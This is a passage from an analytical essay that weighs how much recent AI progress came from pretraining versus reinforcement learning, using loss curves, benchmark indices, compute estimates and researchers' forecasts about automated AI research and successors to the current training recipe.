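| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
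| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |

(Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its GPT-4o figure is for the May 2024 version.)

Kaplan chose these examples to argue that loss does not reflect the effect of RL, so the close match between Epoch AI's scores and Anthropic's matters. The scores differ most for o3, by about two points.

From GPT-4o to o3, the index score rose by about 20 points while the loss hardly changed. A 20-point rise on Epoch AI's index at the frontier, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, took almost 14 months. Most of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 came with o1, the first of these models that OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length. OpenAI then used ten times as much RL for o3, and the score rose by another 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index or 6.5 on Anthropic's, which is useful but much smaller than the gain from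 o1.

RL explains only part of the improvement. o1 and o3 also use far more compute to answer each question, and OpenAI may have improved its other post-training between the models. RL still explains much of the improvement, because it taught the models to use the extra thinking well. The Claude gains are also hard to attribute to RL alone, because Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, which the two earlier models didn't have. The 3- or 4-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 didn't involve this thinking, but it is within the margin of error.

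GPT-4.5 shows what better pretraining could do without this kind of RL. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 9 or 10 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Newer post-training could explain part of that gain, since a later version of GPT-4o scored 1.5 points higher than the first. GPT-4.5 still scored below o1, even though o1's base model was worse at prediction.

So RL on an ordinary base model produced a better system than a stronger base model without reasoning training. The comparison doesn't show how much the same RL would have improved GPT-4.5. In the chess study, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. If that holds for large language models, the gain could have been bigger than the one from GPT-4o to o1.

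GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, a rise of 26 points with little change in loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This fits the data, but the loss would not have shown whether base models became cheaper to run, which would make both RL and long reasoning more affordable.

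RL supplied much of the gain up to 2025. From GPT-5.3 onwards, OpenAI's base models improved quickly, so gains between models of equal loss can no longer account for most of the company's progress. Both pretraining and RL contributed in 2026, but how much each contributed is unknown because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparison of one new base model trained with different amounts of RL.

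### Progress at a fixed loss in open models

Open-weight models allow a broader test, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. In November 2026, Ivanov collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with a linear formula:

$$\text{ECI}\approx a-bL+ct$$

L is the base model's loss, adjusted to be comparable across tokenizers, and t is the finished model's release date. b is the number of points a model gains for each unit decrease in loss, and c is the number of points models gain each year at the same loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

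Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52% estimate, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

For open models, the improvements outside pretraining include learning from the outputs of stronger models, so some of the 6.9 points could come from RL that another company did on a different model.

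The estimate also leaves out any jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1, the largest single gain in OpenAI's data, because all 19 models already reasoned at length. The 52% describes steady improvement after developers had adopted RL for reasoning. That may explain why post-training accounts for about half the progress here but seems to account for most of OpenAI's from 2023 to 2025. The open models' developers were also improving their base models throughout, whereas OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

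Ivanov's result held up when he changed the details of the method. Larger changes, such as using models from only one developer, could move the estimate further, but 52% stayed within the error bars. These checks can't make up for the lack of an experiment. Developers who build better base models may also be better at post-training, and a regression on 19 models can't fully separate the effects of the two.

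The result also doesn't show how long post-training could keep improving a model if its base model never changed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is unclear how much future progress in post-training depends on better base models. They think existing ones may already be good enough for developers to make much more progress with post-training alone. Kaplan objects to a limit on loss for a similar reason. He expects developers who could no longer improve pretraining to scale up RL instead, which he warns may be more dangerous.

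### Company workloads and single training runs

Estimates of compute seem to support a different conclusion from the losses. SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute fell from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share of post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%.

Spending on pretraining may have grown even as its share fell, because the total was growing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI) gives growth rates of about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Over the 11 quarters that SemiAnalysis covers, total spending would have grown about 20-fold at OpenAI's rate and 45-fold at Anthropic's. Pretraining's share fell by a factor of 9.6, so spending on it would have grown between two- and fivefold, while spending on post-training and RL would have grown more than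 200-fold. These figures assume that the compute in SemiAnalysis's estimate grew as fast as each company's total spending, which includes the cost of serving customers.

The shares also cover everything the companies run, so they can differ greatly from the shares for any one model. Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute to pretrain a base model, then trains it with RL five separate times, using 6 units each time, for a mix of experiments and successive releases. RL accounts for 30 of the company's 40 units, or 75%. But each finished model has had 10 units of pretraining and 6 of RL, so RL makes up only 37.5% of its training compute. OpenAI's apparent reuse of one base model for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would have had this effect.

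Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure is about 300 times the number of operations OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that some of these models advanced the frontier, that many used far less than 10^26, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

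Such a run, at 10^26 operations, would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, which was almost $10 billion by You's estimate. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which would raise the cost, but even several times that amount would leave most of the budget for other work.

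Kaplan's figure doesn't separate pretraining operations from RL operations, so it can't confirm or refute SemiAnalysis's estimate. The figure does make it less likely that Anthropic's recent gains came mainly from much larger training runs. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for research, which is compatible with the first statement because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Much of a company's research compute can therefore improve pretraining without being part of a released model's training run.

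### Objections to the loss data

OpenAI's test text is a likely source of bias because it is all the company's own code. Ord objected that recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. He also suspects that the curve's long plateau and sudden drop are an artefact of the measurement. A shift in training data towards code in early 2026 could produce that shape. Raschka accepts the curve as evidence of progress and mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one of the things developers are still working out.

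Ivanov's data partly address this objection. He measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text, using a mixture of three datasets for each. Losses on the three mixtures rose and fell together, and the choice of mixture made little difference to his 52% estimate. However, losses on individual datasets sometimes matched less closely, and OpenAI's test uses code from a single company. Ivanov also studied different models, so his results can't show whether OpenAI's loss on ordinary text turned sharply downwards in February 2026.

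A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the company's figures may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900, its average loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the average rises to about 0.95. This effect could have hidden a real improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter and the later acceleration more dramatic than they were.

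The same effect could make a model look better than it is. A new tokenizer would have to split the same code into about 12% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 on its own. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. But there is no sign that OpenAI changed its tokenizer this way in 2026, and such a change would be easy to correct for. Tokenizers are also unlikely to explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have equal losses but different scores, since the scores don't depend on how a tokenizer splits the test code.

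Leakage is harder to rule out. OpenAI keeps the test files out of training, but programmers copy and adapt code, so similar passages could appear in the training data. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the test code, a newer model trained on their outputs might also predict it unusually well. Either problem would lower the loss without making the model more capable. The new results in mathematics suggest that leakage isn't the main cause of the fall, because training on similar code wouldn't help a model solve an open problem. Leakage could still have had a smaller effect, and better RL could also have contributed to the mathematics results.

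OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 0.1. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 100,000 independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.005. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but testing all the models on the same text removes some of the noise from comparisons between them. The greater risk is that a small sample represents only a few kinds of code.

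Larsen and colleagues add that a company could manipulate the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss on any text that contains one, but it could still be very capable. Such manipulation is a serious problem for a future limit on loss, but it gives little reason to doubt the historical figures, because OpenAI had no such limit to evade when it trained these models.

Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right about the shape of the curve. Anthropic's large drop in November 2026 is also some evidence that pretraining really has improved, because Anthropic used different models and different test code from OpenAI. But Anthropic also tested on code, so an industry-wide shift towards code could have affected both companies' results. OpenAI could largely settle the question by testing the same base models on several kinds of recent text and reporting the loss per character instead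 of per token.

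## Forecasts of the next change in method

The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 also bears on a forecast that Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, made at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that pretraining as the field then knew it would end. He argued that computers would keep improving but developers were running out of text, because there is only one internet. He suggested that agents, synthetic data and models that think more when used might come next.

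Whether Sutskever was right depends on how broadly "as the field then knew it" is read. Base models didn't stop improving, and the steep fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed began more than a year after the talk. But a narrower reading, that developers could no longer rely on adding more human text, looks largely right. By 2026, companies such as NVIDIA and Xiaomi were adding model-written reasoning and records of agents at work to the later part of pretraining. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what made its loss fall, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new kinds of data. Sutskever gave no date or measure, so his forecast is hard to test on either reading.

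### Two criticisms from 2025

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people, and he doubted that scaling up the existing recipe would fix this. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to get a system that learns as well as a person, so this forecast can't be judged until some time between 2030 and 2045.

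Sutskever was right that research would matter more. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the progress, which suggests that the gains of 2026 didn't come mostly from much larger runs of unchanged methods. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, thinks Sutskever was in some ways early, because coding agents have only now made it easy to try out ideas. So far, the new ideas have mostly improved pretraining and reinforcement learning, and they haven't yet produced a different way of training leading agents.

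Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticised RL on the same podcast in October 2025, calling it terrible but better than what came before. He objected that a single final score rewards the wrong turns in an attempt along with the right ones, whereas a person would review the work and decide which parts had been useful. The essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar criticism by counting bits of information.

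Karpathy described the weakness of methods such as GRPO accurately, but RL still produced gains in 2026. On-policy distillation, which scores each token, and GEPA, which uses written reviews, partly remedy the weakness, but neither has made RL unnecessary. Karpathy also expected agents to take about a decade to work as well as a capable employee. His timing would be wrong if they reached that level well before 2035, and he would be wrong that something better than RL is needed if RL with one score per attempt got them there.

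### A forecast from 2019

Sutskever's most accurate forecast about method may be one he made inside OpenAI. 许, in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, reports an August 2026 interview with Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI vice-president who helped develop its reasoning models. Tworek recalled Sutskever saying at a company meeting in early 2019 that OpenAI should train a huge generative model on all the data it could get, then train it with RL.

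In Tworek's account, Sutskever described pretraining followed by reinforcement learning about three years before the January 2022 blog post recommended it. Tworek was recalling this seven years later, so his account may be tidier than what Sutskever said at the time. If it is roughly right, more than five years passed between the idea and o1. OpenAI needed base models good enough to earn rewards, years of exploratory work, and leaders willing to commit a lot of compute. Tworek names Pachocki as one of those leaders. The next method will probably take a similar time to go from a correct idea to a working system, unless automated research speeds it up.

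### What Pachocki expects from pretraining

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At a loss of 0.69, a model typically gives the true next token a 50% chance. If the loss kept falling at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year, it would take about five or six months to fall from 0.76 to this range.

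OpenAI can easily check whether its models reach the window, but the test code is private, so everyone else must rely on its figures. The claim about capabilities is harder to test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Without such predictions, almost any impressive result could be counted as a success. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a model inside the window that could do little more than the models at 0.76. The first part would not be refuted if 2027 passed without an avalanche, because Pachocki only called one conceivable.

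Raschka predicts, more modestly, that the big laboratories will keep investing in pretraining even though RL gets most of the attention. He would be wrong if they reused old base models indefinitely. OpenAI seems to have relied on old base models for a while, but it has since trained better ones.

Pretraining could also change without disappearing. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a developer might make a limit on pretraining loss hard to apply by using a different training objective, either predicting several tokens at once or filling in hidden parts of a text. Either objective would still teach a model from a large body of existing data, and RL could follow as before.

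### What might make the recipe stall

In *What comes after AGI?*, Google DeepMind researcher Genewein (2026) lists paradigm shifts in the technology as one of four routes from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. The others are larger models and more data, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. besthub.dev's *Google DeepMind Paper Maps 4 Paths and 6 Bottlenecks*, a summary of a paper on the same routes, describes a paradigm shift as a move beyond today's large-scale pretraining followed by fine-tuning and RL, and says more scale alone may or may not be enough.

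Of these routes, only the paradigm shift requires a successor to pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Better coordination could combine many agents trained with the current method, and self-improving AI might improve that method or replace it. The list is a weak forecast because almost any outcome would fit one of the routes. It would be more useful if it gave a date by which scaling should stop producing gains.

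Three researchers raised more specific worries in a September 2026 discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Patel asked them to suppose that superintelligence did not exist in 2036 and to give the most likely technical reason, so they were explaining a hypothetical failure rather than predicting one.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that models might become extremely good at everything developers put into a benchmark or an environment but never generalise well beyond it. This would be a bigger problem if continual learning also proved too hard. He thinks this failure to generalise is unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. In the open experiments with agents, however, training transferred little to other kinds of task. His view would look wrong if developers kept adding environments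 for years and agents still improved mainly on tasks like those they had practised.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who start to notice its limits after about a month. Each model catches up with people in some areas, but weaker judgement and difficulty checking its own work still hold it back. He said it was hard to predict how many more times this would happen. His account doesn't require a new method, since the same one could produce every model in the cycle. His account would be wrong if one new model removed most of the remaining bottlenecks at once.

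Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the company Baseten, asked how far "transformer + RL, basically the current recipe" is from the best learner that could run on a chip. (The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all language models.) A successor would have little to add if the distance is small. If it is large, a much better method exists, but small improvements to the current one might never lead to it. Silver and Sutton have both based their programmes on the distance being large, though no experiment has measured it.

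### How automated research could find a successor

If AI systems take over AI research, they could test many more alternatives to the current method than people have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

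These probabilities are for AI capabilities and don't cover whether developers will still use pretraining followed by RL. They are relevant because a system that can replace the best researchers could also look for a new training method. If no such system exists at the end of 2027 and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the main forecast will have been wrong.

The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They treat this as a failure of the model and have moved their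 dates earlier, but the failure is also a reason to be cautious about the new dates. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI might be especially good at this kind of research because it has solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields. Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because a laboratory wants methods that work and doesn't need a new theory to explain them.

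His example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Many of them had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on distant parts of a text. Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. Automated researchers, which can read everything and try many combinations, might avoid such a delay.

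The example has two weaknesses. It is much easier to choose the right ideas from 2015 after seeing which of them worked. The transformer also made large-scale pretraining more effective because it was a better network to train, and an equally important discovery today could likewise improve the two-stage recipe instead of ending it.

Tworek now runs Core Automation, a company that wants to use coding agents to develop new architectures, and he calls the transformer the bottleneck. His goal is a model that learns from its users while they use it. Much of the learning would then happen after release, which could make pretraining followed by RL less important. But Tworek also considers large-scale RL a necessary step towards general intelligence, so his company could replace the transformer and still pretrain its models before training them with RL.

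He estimates that human researchers will play an important part for at least two more years. After that, he expects AI to handle the whole process, from proposing an idea to testing it. His forecast will have been too optimistic if people are still choosing most of the important experiments in late 2028. He admits that current agents are poor at open-ended exploration and at forming precise hypotheses, the skills that seem most necessary for finding a successor to the current method.

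### Why automation may improve the recipe first

Lambert expects AI to automate the parts of AI development that have clear measures, such as training speed and the cost of each answer. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10–30% after announcing its price. He also thinks AI could automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least choosing architectures and data for the current class of models. He expects these changes to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". He would be wrong if automated research produced a new kind of model within a few years.

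This is the more convincing account of the near future, because testing a new training method takes computing time as well as programming. Tworek says that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would make research 30 times as fast. If the month is 20 days of programming and 10 days of computing, and agents finish the programming in one day, the experiment still takes 11 days, which is only about 2.7 times as fast. A 30-fold gain would also require a much shorter training run.

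Shorter runs can mislead, though. An automated search that judged every idea by a quick test would have rejected the RL settings that did best in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, because they started slowly. It would be even more likely to reject an unfamiliar method that needed months of tuning. Better automated researchers might learn to allow for this, but they would still need some long runs to learn from.

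The available evidence doesn't show that a search for successor methods has taken off. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert asked Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, in September what OpenAI and Anthropic might be seeing internally. Denain was most struck by OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which was doubling every month. But the chart of that spending may have missed their earlier use of ChatGPT, and he did not consider it strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration within six months. He and Lambert were both very uncertain about where this was heading.

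Denain suggested that a surge in pretraining "compute multipliers", which measure how much less compute a new method needs for the same result, could be an early sign of automated research taking off. Two months later he helped analyse the steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models, which could reflect larger multipliers, more compute or both. If the multipliers are surging, that takeoff may have begun, but its first large result would be better pretraining.

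### What holds the recipe in place

According to Tworek, no one has replaced the transformer because alternatives are too hard to try. New architectures were difficult to program, and a researcher whose small test succeeded still had to persuade colleagues and obtain a lot of compute. Large companies also have good financial reasons to keep scaling what works. Cheap coding agents remove the programming difficulty, but the other obstacles remain.

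Testing 1,000 ideas at 1% of full scale and then running the best ten at full scale would cost roughly $2.8 billion. This assumes that a full-scale run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so each small test costs $1.4 million and each of the two rounds costs $1.4 billion. The total is a little over a quarter of what Anthropic spends on computing in three months, so the largest laboratories could afford such a search if they thought it worthwhile. Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion would not cover the first round.

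Chips are a weaker barrier for now. Lambert points out that graphics processors can support a wide range of architectures. In the longer term, he expects companies to design chips and models together, which could make them orders of magnitude more efficient. That would also make switching harder, because a new method would have to run on hardware built for the current one. A new method would therefore have a better chance before those chips arrive.

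Laboratories have also spent heavily on environments. Lambert says a surprising number of companies that sell RL data have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. Many researchers complain about the data's quality, but the leading laboratories still find it worth paying for. This spending gives laboratories a reason to keep RL only in the broad sense of learning from scored attempts, since evolution strategies and other such methods could use the same environments. A method that learned without scored tasks would make most of these environments useless.

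Researchers' experience also favours the existing recipe. The most respected researchers today are those who can make an idea work in very large, complicated computing systems, and most of their experience is with transformers and RL. Lambert expects coding agents to take over much of this engineering, which would make good ideas more valuable than skill in implementing them. People with unusual ideas would then need less help from large engineering teams.

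Even a company starting afresh tends to choose the same method. Microsoft AI developed MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distilling abilities from other models, and still used pretraining followed by RL. It designed the RL stage to keep producing steady gains over many thousands of steps. Existing models can't have forced that choice of method. Microsoft AI could hire people who knew the method, buy chips that suited it and predict roughly how much more compute would improve the model. No rival method yet offers all of these advantages at the same scale.
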